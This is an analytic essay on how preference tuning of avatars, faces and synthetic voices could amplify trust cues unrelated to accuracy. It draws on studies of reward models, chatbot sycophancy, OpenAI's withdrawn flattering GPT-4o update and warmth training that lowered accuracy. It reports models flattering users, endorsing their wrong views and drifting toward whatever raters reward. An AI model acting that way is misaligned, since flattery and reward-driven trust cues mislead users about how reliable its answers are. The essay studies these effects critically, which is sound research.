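In these experiments, people's impressions changed more readily than their behaviour, and each sometimes changed without the other. One reason is that ratings can rise gradually, while many decisions are yes or no. Suppose a user follows any assistant she rates above 4 out of 7 for trustworthiness. A new face that raises her rating from 5 to 6 won't change what she does, but one that raises it from 3.5 to 4.5 will. The same trust cue could therefore have no effect on the behaviour of people who already use an AI system happily and a large effect on people who are undecided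 about it.

Experiments also differ in how much other information people have. In trust games with Barrow and Moore's robot faces and Machneva and colleagues' cartoon avatars, people did act on their impressions, but they saw many faces, one after another, and had little else to tell their partners apart. In the voice and chatbot experiments that found no difference in how much money people entrusted, each person met only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

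Most people probably talk to one avatar at a time and judge it partly by its answers. But someone choosing between several avatars in an app store is much more like Barrow and Moore's participants. An avatar's looks may therefore influence which system people pick more than whether they follow its advice, though none of these experiments tested both effects.

### What a better experiment would need

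Almost all of these encounters were short. Participants watched a one-minute video or chatted for a few minutes with a system they would probably never use again. Someone who talks to the same avatar every day might become attached to it or might stop noticing its face within a week.

Some of the manipulations were also too weak for a null result to mean much. Genç and colleagues found that their fundraiser's manner didn't affect donations, but when they checked whether people could recognise that manner, only about a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive version identified it as submissive.

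None of these experiments used a face optimised for trust, which is the largest gap in the evidence. They compared realistic avatars with cartoons, or a cheerful voice with a flat one. A direct test would create two versions of one face that differ along a trustworthiness direction like the one Peterson and colleagues found, attach both to the same model, and show each participant only one. Researchers would then count how often people followed the model's advice, separately for right and wrong answers.

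Such an experiment would need about 400 participants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. Smaller effects could still matter to a company with many users. If ten million people each received one wrong answer, a face that raised the share who followed that answer from 50% to 51% would mislead another 100,000 people. Detecting that difference would take nearly 40,000 participants per version, which is far beyond most laboratories but easy for a company that can show different faces to its own users.

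## How are avatars and synthetic voices trained on human preferences?

Developers already optimise avatars and synthetic voices for human approval, though the published systems aim at natural movement or human-sounding speech, not at seeming trustworthy. Developers show people several outputs, record which ones they prefer, and train the generator to produce more like those. This method, called preference tuning, had its first big successes with chatbot text.

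### From comparisons to a reward

It is hard to write a formula for a natural smile, but people can easily pick the better of two clips. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each output a score *r*. The scores should predict the choices:

*P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks one clip over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being picked. A clip that is 1 point ahead has a 73% chance, and one that is 2 points ahead has an 88% chance. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities.

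For each pair of clips, the reward model's training loss is −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), where r is the score the model gives a clip. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. Developers adjust the model to make the average loss as small as they can, and it can then score clips that nobody has rated. If raters split 73 to 27 over a pair, the best fit is a gap of 1 point. The gap would be the same whether every rater was slightly unsure or about a quarter of them firmly preferred the other clip.

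The developers then train the generator to maximise:

*average reward − β × (distance from the original generator)*

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the generator's outputs have changed. Without this penalty, the generator could drift towards strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. JD's SpeechTeam (2025), in *JoyVoice*, a paper on the Chinese retailer's speech generator, sets out the algebra. The best possible generator under this rule satisfies:

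*new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)*

Suppose a generator makes a listening avatar smile half the time, and the smile scores 1 point higher than a solemn face. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the tuned avatar smiles 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer the smile. With β = 0.2, it smiles 99.3% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore give almost every user a behaviour that only a moderate majority of raters prefer.

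Direct preference optimisation reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula gives the reward in terms of the two generators:

*r = β × log(new probability / original probability) + constant*

The constant is the same for any two responses to the same input, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives:

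*P(i preferred to j) = σ(β × [log(π(i)/π₀(i)) − log(π(j)/π₀(j))])*

π is the probability under the new generator and π₀ the probability under the original. Developers adjust the generator itself until this formula predicts the raters' choices. If the new generator is twice as likely as the original to produce *i* and half as likely to produce *j*, then with β = 1 the formula gives odds of 4 to 1 that a rater prefers *i*.

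### A face that listens

In *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied direct preference optimisation to an avatar's facial expressions while someone talks to it. They first trained a model on recorded conversations to predict a listener's expression and head movements from the speaker's video and words. A weakness of this kind of imitation is that it treats bored and attentive listeners as equally good examples.

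For each clip of a speaker, the model then produced four candidate reactions, and the researchers added the real listener's reaction as a fifth. Annotators watched all five and rated them for empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. A weighted sum turned the four ratings into one score:

*score = a₁ × empathy + a₂ × appropriateness + a₃ × engagement + a₄ × naturalness*

The weights add up to 1. Tuning used the highest-scoring reaction as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example, and left out the three in between.

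The weights can determine which reaction scores higher. Suppose a broad smile gets ratings of 4, 2, 5 and 4, in the order of the formula, and a quiet, attentive look gets 3, 5, 3 and 4. With equal weights, both score 3.75. If engagement has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the smile scores 4.0 and the attentive look 3.6.

Chen and colleagues worried that annotators would confuse an appealing or realistic face with a good expression, and that the model would then learn from these mistaken judgements. Their model therefore controls only the expression and pose of a 3D head. All the candidates for a clip had the same head shape, so annotators could not prefer one for its bone structure.

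This stops raters from rewarding a trustworthy-looking face shape, but the model can still learn to smile more, and smiling is a trust cue. The tuned model didn't learn to smile at everything, though. When a speaker in one of the paper's examples describes people who weren't sober, it looks serious, while a rival system smiles.

In the final test, 25 students and graduates rated the results on five-point scales.

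| Rating | Imitation only | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Empathy | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Engagement | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Naturalness | 3.3 | 4.5 |

These are large gains for one round of tuning. On one of the two datasets, the tuned faces' reactions also differed more from those of the real listeners, with the average error rising by 18%. That isn't necessarily a fault, because many reactions can suit the same remark. When Chen and colleagues replaced the preferences with random ones, the error more than tripled, so the real ratings contained useful information.

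But the tuning had optimised for the same four questions that the participants answered, so high scores were expected. The participants also watched recordings of someone else's conversation, so the test couldn't show whether people who talked to the avatar themselves would find its constant attentiveness reassuring or tiresome.

### A deployed system

*Avatar V* (HeyGen Research, 2026) describes a system that has served millions of requests. A user supplies a short video of a person, a soundtrack and a description of a scene, and the system produces a video of that person speaking. Human feedback comes in the last of five training stages. The rewards cover resemblance to the person, natural movement and visual quality. A penalty keeps the tuned model close to the earlier one.

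HeyGen mainly uses group relative policy optimisation. The generator makes several videos from the same input, and training compares each video's score with the group's average. If four videos score 3.0, 3.2, 3.6 and 4.2, the average is 3.5, so training makes the generator more likely to produce videos like the last two and less likely to produce videos like the first two. HeyGen can also use direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of videos that annotators have compared for resemblance, natural expression and lip sync.

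More than 100 freelancers do this work. They earn bonuses for agreeing with the reviewers who check their answers, and those who fall below a threshold have to recalibrate. HeyGen reports that agreement stays above 85%. Rewarding agreement makes sense when annotators are spotting deformed teeth, but when they are choosing the more natural expression, it also rewards them for guessing what the reviewer likes. Some of the reported agreement may therefore come from the bonuses.

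The reward for resemblance should limit how far tuning can change a customer's face. If the system gave her smoother skin and a kinder mouth, it should lose points for looking less like her. HeyGen's annotators criticised rival systems for smoothing skin too much. This limit on tuning depends on having a particular person to resemble. A company can choose whom to film as the presenter for its help page, and none of the stated rewards affects that choice.

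HeyGen also asked annotators to compare Avatar V's videos with those of four competitors and pick the one they preferred overall. Avatar V won between 68.9% and 85.7% of these comparisons, depending on the competitor. The annotators came from HeyGen's own annotation system, but they didn't know which system had made which video. Overall preference also covers much more than the stated rewards. An annotator could pick a video because the speaker seemed honest, and the results wouldn't distinguish that vote from one cast because the speaker's teeth looked sharper.

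The generated videos are good, but three annotators who each compared 18 of them with real recordings still identified the real one 77.8% of the time.

### What a reward model picks up

A reward model can predict people's choices well without using the information those people were supposed to judge. *FMReward* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected choices for 65,574 pairs of animated 3D faces. Both faces in a pair moved to the same recorded speech, and annotators picked the one whose motion suited the speech better. A reward model trained on four-fifths of the pairs predicted the majority choice in 94.03% of the rest.

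They then trained a version that couldn't hear the speech. It was right 93.79% of the time.

The annotators probably paid attention to the sound, because a existing tool that measures only how well lips match speech matched their choices on 89.3% of pairs. But the faces came from four animation systems and from recordings of real people. In this dataset, the poor systems that produce jerky movements also tend to get the lips wrong, so a reward model could do well by detecting jerkiness. It would then reward smooth motion instead of good lip-syncing, and a generator optimised for its score might learn to produce the first without the second.

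Wu and colleagues used the score to tune a generator. The average reward rose from 1.05 to 2.41 in 240 training steps, compared with more than 100,000 steps for the original training. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer a typical tuned animation to a typical untuned one about 80% of the time. The error in lip position hardly changed (from 9.78 mm to 9.73 mm), and upper-face movement became slightly less accurate. Most of the gain in reward came within the first 60 steps, so once the reward model exists, a developer can quickly change what a generator produces with little extra training.

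Wu and colleagues also use a different penalty from the standard one. It limits how much the generator changes from one training step to the next, so it wouldn't by itself prevent a large change over many small steps. They alternate training under this penalty with the original training task, which pulls the generator back towards real facial movement.

### Tuning a voice

In *GSRM* (2026), Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues built a reward model at Meta to make an AI system's speech sound more natural. They collected 6,579 synthetic dialogues of about 49 seconds each, and an average of nearly seven people rated each one. The raters judged how expressive the speech was, whether the expression suited the context, and how natural the intonation, pacing, breaths and hesitations sounded. They also noted mispronunciations and rated how human the speech sounded overall.

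The raters disagreed a good deal. When Shen and colleagues split each dialogue's raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings of human-likeness correlated at 0.53. They call this strong agreement, but averaging three or four people's ratings evens out some of their differences. By the formula for the reliability of an average, two individual raters would correlate at only about 0.25, a little below the 0.32 for the trustworthiness of "hello". People seem to disagree about as much over which voices sound natural as over which sound trustworthy.

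The reward model listens to a recording, writes an explanation, and then gives its scores. To teach it to do this, the researchers used software to measure the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel, and gave the measurements to GPT-4o, which wrote comments on each sentence. They then gave GPT-4o the human ratings as well, and told it to write reasons that led to exactly those ratings without revealing that it had seen them. Because GPT-4o wrote these reasons to fit ratings it already had, a convincing reason isn't good evidence of why people liked a voice.

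The sentence-by-sentence comments helped the model predict human ratings, and removing them lowered the correlation by about 0.08. Removing the pitch measurements lowered it by more than 0.12, a bigger drop than from removing loudness or length. On dialogues from a different speech system, the full model's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, close to the 0.53 correlation between the ratings of two groups of people.

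During tuning, the speech system gave four spoken answers to each of 9,200 prompts. The reward was the plain average of all the speech ratings and a score for simple, conversational language. The training used the same group method as HeyGen's. Five people then compared the original and tuned systems' answers to each of 50 new prompts. The tuned system won on overall naturalness for 82% of the prompts, lost for 12% and tied for the rest.

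That is strong evidence that tuning can change how a voice comes across. The reward doesn't include a rating for correctness, so a fluent wrong answer could score as highly as a fluent right one.

### The same words, read and heard

People who hear answers often prefer different ones from people who read them, so preferences collected in text may not suit a voice assistant, although reusing them would save money. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 prompts with two chatbot answers each. Some of its 94 participants read the answers, and the others heard them in a synthetic voice. About nine readers and nine listeners rated each answer from 1 to 100.

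Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, when about 50 would match by chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, so if readers and listeners had identical tastes, their averages should correlate at about 0.77. By the formula for choosing between two strangers, they would then prefer the same answer about 78% of the time. This is a rough benchmark, because the reliabilities cover all 200 answers, and two answers to the same prompt may be harder to tell apart. With only 100 prompts, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 43% to 63%, but even 63% is well below 78%.

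People did not consistently favour one answer in either format. The preferred answer changed between formats for 68% of prompts that relied on the previous turn of the conversation, against 35% of prompts that made sense alone. Longer answers got higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was weaker in audio, where people can't see how long an answer is before hearing it.

Listeners also chose between answers on smaller differences, rating the one they preferred 28 points higher on average, compared with 42 points for readers. A more expressive voice seemed to widen the gap, although the evidence was weak after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.079). Listeners who thought a recording sounded better also tended to rate the answer itself more highly. So preferences collected from text can be wrong for a voice assistant, and those collected from audio may partly reflect the voice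 rather than the words.

### What the raters are asked

Some systems use preference tuning without asking people which output they prefer. *JoyVoice* builds its preference pairs by running each recording through speech recognition and ranking recordings with no transcript errors above those with any. In one version of the system, this reduced the error rate on a Chinese test from 1.13% to 0.73%. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses automatic scores to build 165,700 pairs. One of those scores predicts how good people would think the audio sounds, so human preferences still influence the training indirectly.

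| Source | What it tunes | Who or what judges | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | a listener's expressions | annotators | empathy, appropriateness, engagement, naturalness |
| *Avatar V* | videos of a person talking | annotators and reward models | resemblance, natural movement and expression, lip-syncing, visual quality |
| Wu and colleagues | facial movement during speech | a reward model trained on annotators' choices | which movement suits the audio better |
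| Shen and colleagues | an AI system's speech | a reward model trained mainly on human ratings | expressiveness, intonation, pacing, breaths and hesitations, pronunciation, human-likeness, simple language |
| *JoyVoice* | speech generated from text | speech recognition | transcription errors |
| Arora and colleagues | spoken conversation | automatic scores | coherence and relevance, audio quality, transcription errors, similarity to a human speaker's emotion |

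None of these six systems lists perceived trustworthiness as a reward, but the sample is small and companies don't have to publish their reward models, so others may well use it. Some of the criteria, such as empathy and appropriate emotion, come fairly close and might implicitly favour trust cues. Shen and colleagues also trained their model to judge how well an answer fits the conversation, with instructions that favoured a friendly and engaging tone by default, but they left this score out of the final reward.

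Adding perceived trustworthiness to the training objective would not be technically difficult. Peterson and colleagues' equation already predicts how trustworthy people will find a face from its coordinates, and a developer could use that prediction as the reward. Shen and colleagues could also have asked their raters how trustworthy each recording sounded.

A company could also skip the raters and test different faces or voices on its customers, then keep whichever brought higher satisfaction, retention or sales. Little is public about whether companies do this. HeyGen says blinded comparisons between versions of its model help it decide what to release, but its report includes no results for satisfaction, retention or sales.

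## Would tuning on user approval converge on uninformative trust cues?

Tuning an avatar on user approval would probably strengthen its trust cues, whether or not the system behind it was reliable. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a talking avatar or a synthetic voice. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots and image generators. When developers train them on preferences, chatbots can become more sycophantic and image generators start to produce more attractive faces.

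The argument has three premises:

1. Users approve more of an avatar that has the trust cue than of one that lacks it.
2. Tuning can change the cue.
3. Nothing in the score that the tuning maximises counts against the cue.

If all three are true, tuning will strengthen the cue, even if the developer doesn't want this or know the cue exists.

### A small model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a user's approval of a response depends on the quality of the answer, *Q*, and the strength of a trust cue, *C*, such as the warmth of the avatar's smile:

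*approval = aQ + cC*

Before tuning, quality and the cue vary independently from one response to the next. Both follow normal distributions, with variances σ²_Q and σ²_C. The developer then tunes the system on approval, with the usual penalty of weight β. For normal distributions, the best generator under this penalty has higher averages and the same spread:

*rise in quality = aσ²_Q / β*

*rise in cue = cσ²_C / β*

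With a = 1, c = 0.3, β = 0.5, σ²_Q = 0.1 and σ²_C = 1, quality rises by 0.2 and the cue by 0.6. Raters give a unit of quality more than three times as much weight as a unit of the cue, but the cue rises three times as much because the system's smiles vary much more than the quality of its answers.

The gain in approval is more evenly split, with 0.20 from better answers and 0.18 from the warmer smile. A company that saw only the total rise of 0.38 couldn't tell how much came from each. If it tuned only the avatar, the answers would stay the same, and the whole gain would come from the cue.

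Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that doesn't need normal distributions. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference tuning.) When the penalty is strong, tuning changes the average level of any behaviour by approximately:

*covariance of the behaviour with the reward, among the original outputs / β*

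A cue can therefore grow even if raters ignore it. Suppose c = 0, but the system's better answers tend to come with warmer smiles (correlation 0.5). The covariance between the smile and approval is then 0.5 × √0.1 × 1, or about 0.16, so the smile still grows by about 0.32.

In the model so far, weakening the penalty makes the average smile warmer without limit, but the smiles stay as varied as before, so they don't converge. They would converge only if users had a favourite level of warmth. Replacing 0.3C with 0.3C − 0.1C², which is highest at C = 1.5, represents such a preference.

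| Penalty weight β | Average strength of the cue | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | 1.46 | 0.16 |

Users plausibly prefer each trust cue at some level below its maximum, because a smile can be too broad and a voice too eager. If so, companies that tuned on users with similar tastes would end up with similar avatars, even without copying one another.

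### Sycophancy in chatbots

Sycophancy is a useful comparison because agreeing with users can please them without making an answer more accurate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how users react to it. The 11 language models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, because on general requests for advice the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

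In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted its competence and integrity more (by 0.43 and 0.45 points), and were more inclined to use it again.

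The evidence for these results is stronger than it was in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The published version adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people. In the new experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. They trusted the reply more, but sycophancy affected their judgment about as much as before. But all three experiments come from the same team, and none has a neutral condition, so some of the gap in trust may be because people disliked a chatbot that criticised them, rather than because they liked one that agreed.

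Before this work, researchers had mostly measured sycophancy without asking users about it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common methods in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* and found that none measured how people perceive the behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues show that users approve of sycophancy, but didn't train a model on that approval. Shapira and colleagues come closer by using publicly available reward models to score responses to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

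To see what optimisation would do, they had a language model write several answers to each question and kept only the one that a reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answers became more sycophantic where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. A fully tuned version of the language model was also more sycophantic than the version before tuning.

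So optimisation can strengthen or weaken sycophancy, depending on what the reward favours. On most of these questions, the reward favoured true answers. That is less reassuring for avatars, because a reward model can learn to score wrong answers lower, but when an avatar's expressions are unrelated to the system's accuracy, no expression is incorrect and so none can be scored lower for that reason.

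### An update that users liked

The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

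Giving users' ratings more weight can easily turn training that reduces flattery into training that increases it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal subtracts 0.2 points for each unit of flattery and users' ratings add 0.3. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total score and ratings make up the rest, each unit of flattery lowers the score by 0.10 points, so training reduces flattery. At 60%, the two effects cancel out. At 50%, each unit raises the score by 0.05 points, so training increases flattery.

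OpenAI released the update without a test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions over theirs.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and several things changed at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. It does show that the premises can all be true in a real product, and that a company can notice the problem and reverse it within days. But flattery leaves sentences that people can quote and complain about, whereas an update that made an avatar's resting face slightly kinder would give them much less to report.

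### When nobody rewards the behaviour

Developers can also increase sycophancy without rewarding it in any single example. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked an open model, OLMo-3-7B, questions it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% of the time afterwards.

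The tuning data contained no obvious cases of this behaviour. In much of it, a large language model had written the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers. The large model wrote better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. OLMo seems to have learned both differences. When the researchers relabelled that part of the data so that the small model's answers were preferred, the tuned model gave in only 0.6% of the time. Removing suspicious examples hardly helped, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

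This resembles the case in the small model where smiling increases although raters ignore it. An avatar developer could make the same mistake by training on pairs of videos from a good animation system and a poor one. If the good system also produced more smiles, the tuned avatar might learn to smile more, even if annotators had judged only the lip-syncing.

But preference tuning doesn't always have this effect. Another open model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic when it was tuned on preference pairs from a range of models. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on pairs from one large and one small model, its sycophancy more than doubled.

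### Training a chatbot to be warm

Warmth is closer to a trust cue than agreement is, and training a chatbot to be warm can make its answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five language models on the rewritten responses and tested them on general knowledge, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

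The warm models were wrong more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad. The researchers also trained three of the models on a cold style, and those did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself did not cause the extra errors. The warm models did nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

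The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports the same average effect but makes the cold-style comparison on two models instead of three. The published title makes the weaker claim that such training "can" reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to imitate warm examples and did not use preference tuning, so their results are evidence that a warm manner can lower accuracy but don't show whether tuning on user approval would produce that manner.

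If training a model to sound warm also makes it less accurate, warmth is worse than an uninformative cue. Its validity would be negative, because the warmer of two otherwise similar systems would tend to be wrong more often.

### How much carries over to faces and voices

The mathematics of tuning is the same whether the output is a sentence or an avatar's smile. The two cues may differ in how much they influence users' approval and in whether changing them affects the answers.

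Approval may depend much less on an avatar's looks than on whether the chatbot takes the user's side. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant overall effect on rated quality, trust or willingness to return. A pleasant face may likewise matter little when the chatbot has just told users they were right.

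When only the avatar is tuned, however, a small effect on approval can be enough to strengthen the cue. Suppose that making the cue stronger by one standard deviation adds 0.05 to approval. In a direct comparison, people would choose the avatar with the stronger cue about 51.2% of the time. A company would need about 12,500 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this, which is feasible for a popular product. With a penalty weight of 0.05, tuning would strengthen the cue by one standard deviation. Approval would rise by only 0.05, but the avatar would look noticeably different.

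A voice seems to affect approval, since listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' study tended to rate answers higher when they liked the sound of the recording. Training a voice assistant on such ratings would reward a more appealing voice, even if the developer meant to improve only the answers.

The loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found should not occur when separate software adds a face to finished answers, because changing the face does not change the language model. It could occur in systems where one model produces both the words and the voice, because tuning for a warmer voice might also change what the system says. Nobody seems to have measured this.

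### Evidence from pictures of faces

The closest evidence on faces comes from still images. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. They compared only the real ones, so differences in generation quality could not affect the result. People tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked about image quality, and this tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

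Faces that people found trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker. They may have ranked higher just because they were attractive. The same people supplied both the rankings and the ratings, so liking a picture could have raised both.

Mannering and colleagues then looked for the same preference in reward models for images. They altered 100 faces on 40 features, one at a time, and scored the results. In four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the feature that correlated most strongly with the score (0.49 to 0.68). The fifth, trained on people's ratings of accuracy to the text, image quality and harmlessness, had a correlation of only 0.30. Two comparison models not trained on human preferences showed no such pattern.

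Finally, they tuned two image generators on these rewards. The faces became more attractive, according to a neural network trained to predict attractiveness, and also younger and more often female. They also asked a generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its output to raise the reward. The average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward was supposed to measure, among other things, how well a picture matched the request, but raising it produced the opposite of what they had asked for.

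This is good evidence that tuning on general approval can change faces in ways nobody asked for. Attractiveness is also partly a trust cue. Given the overlap Wedel and colleagues found between the attractiveness and trustworthiness directions, a step towards attractiveness should raise perceived trustworthiness about half as much as an equal step towards trustworthiness would. But the tuned images are portraits, and Mannering and colleagues did not ask people to rate how trustworthy the faces looked.

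Image generators already on the market show a similar pattern. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that faces from 27 generators were generally more attractive than faces in photographs, according to both software and human raters. The software scored about 23% of the generated faces above the median professional fashion model. The cause is less clear here, because training on flattering photographs could produce this pattern without any preference tuning.

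The shift also differs between women and men. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compared the faces that Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, produced for neutral requests with those it produced for requests for attractive and unattractive people. Women generated from neutral requests looked more like the attractive women, while men generated from neutral requests looked more like the unattractive men.

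Tuning may also produce strange flaws rather than an attractive face, so a company that tuned its avatar too hard might make it look less trustworthy. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes image generators that, after long tuning on a learned reward, began adding people to scenes that didn't call for any and drifted towards a cartoon style, while a separate measure of quality stalled or fell. In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025), the reward was how closely the face in a generated video matched the face in the corresponding real video. Without safeguards, including the usual penalty, the generator stuck too closely to its starting picture, and the faces became stiff and expressionless.

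Testing this directly would take fairly little effort. Researchers could tune an avatar's expressions on users' approval while keeping its answers fixed, then ask new people to rate its trustworthiness before and after tuning. Wu and colleagues' tuning took little extra training, so most of the work would probably be collecting the approval ratings.

### One face for everyone, or one each

The result of the tuning depends on whose approval the company uses. If it pools all users' feedback, the reward model learns their average taste, and differences between users mostly cancel out.

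Ana and Cara, the two imaginary judges from earlier, are an extreme example. Ana's weights for a face's two coordinates are 0.6 and −0.2, and Cara's are −0.5 and 0.1, so the averages are only 0.05 and −0.05. The table shows how tuning changes their ratings if β = 0.5 and both coordinates have a variance of 1.

| Feedback used | Change in the face's coordinates | Change in Ana's rating | Change in Cara's rating |
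|---|---|---|---|
| Both users' together | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Ana's only | +1.2, −0.4 | +0.80 | −0.64 |
| Cara's only | −1.0, +0.2 | −0.64 | +0.52 |

If each user gets a separately tuned face, the average gain is 0.66 points. With one face for both, it is 0.01.

For larger groups in this model, the average gain from a single shared face, divided by the average gain from individual faces, equals the shared fraction of people's stable preferences among faces. Lavan and Sutherland found roughly equal shared and individual contributions to trustworthiness ratings, which would make individual tuning about twice as effective as a single shared face. Todorov and colleagues put the shared fraction under 10%, which would make individual tuning more than ten times as effective. That estimate is probably too high, because their figure counts general leniency as individual taste.

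This calculation assumes that the company knows each user's taste perfectly. In practice, most people rarely rate anything, and their ratings are noisy. A company could start everyone with the popular face and adjust it slowly, or put users with similar tastes into groups. It could also let people choose, which requires no training. Someone's favourite of 20 random faces will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for that person's own taste.

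OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the withdrawn update, says that a single default can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users, which is a reason to offer several personalities. Doing so might reduce the pressure to please everyone with one personality, but it could also let each user settle on the one that pleases them most.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater may not hold that belief. The researchers haven't tested this, but it would apply to most feedback inside a product, which comes from the people who asked the questions.

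Personalised tuning could therefore give each of thousands of users a different face that seems trustworthy to that user. The faces would have little else in common, and a panel of outside judges might rate them as ordinary.

### What might prevent it

Raters and reward models already judge many other qualities, such as lip-syncing and resemblance. In the small model, judging qualities that are independent of the cue doesn't limit how much tuning raises the cue, because that rise, cσ²_C/β, doesn't depend on anything else in the score. The rise is smaller if the weights have to add up to a fixed total, as they do in Chen and colleagues' formula, because each new quality then reduces the weight of the others. It is also smaller if a new quality conflicts with the cue, as HeyGen's reward for resemblance does when tuning would change a customer's face.

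Some trust cues backfire, as emotional expressions did in avatars for health and tourism apps. Tuning would reduce those cues, since users would give them lower ratings. It is therefore harder to predict what the tuned avatar would be like, but the argument still holds because tuning keeps whatever users turn out to like. An automatic process with no theory of trust could win more trust than designers who assume that more emotion is always better.

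A company might also tune on something other than approval. Genç and colleagues' pessimistic AI fundraisers seemed less trustworthy but may have raised slightly more money. If that result is real, a charity that tuned its avatar on donations could end up with one people trusted less.

The most serious objection is that users punish errors they notice, which gives a developer who tunes the answers a strong reason to make them accurate. But when only the avatar changes, a wrong answer lowers approval equally for every version, so the difference in approval between faces stays the same. That difference would change only if people were angrier about being misled by a trustworthy-looking face. Suppose such a face normally adds 0.3 points to approval but loses an extra point whenever the user catches a mistake. It would still raise average approval if users caught mistakes in fewer than 30% of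 conversations. Only mistakes caught before the user gives a rating would count, and people often press thumbs-up within seconds of reading an answer.

Developers can score accuracy separately, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. That should help where a warm manner makes the answers less accurate. It does nothing when the avatar's face is separate from the system that writes the answers, because the answers are equally accurate whichever face delivers them.

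To stop the drift in a face, the developer has to act on the cue itself. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops tuning from making a chatbot more sycophantic. In the small model, the equivalent is to subtract 0.3C from the score, which keeps the cue where it started and still lets quality rise by 0.2. Mannering and colleagues tried a similar correction on image rewards, adjusting each score for the face's predicted attractiveness. For one reward model and generator, this cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They didn't tune a generator on the corrected scores, so it is unclear whether the correction would still work once a generator was optimised against it. The generator might end up producing faces that people like but that the attractiveness predictor underrates.

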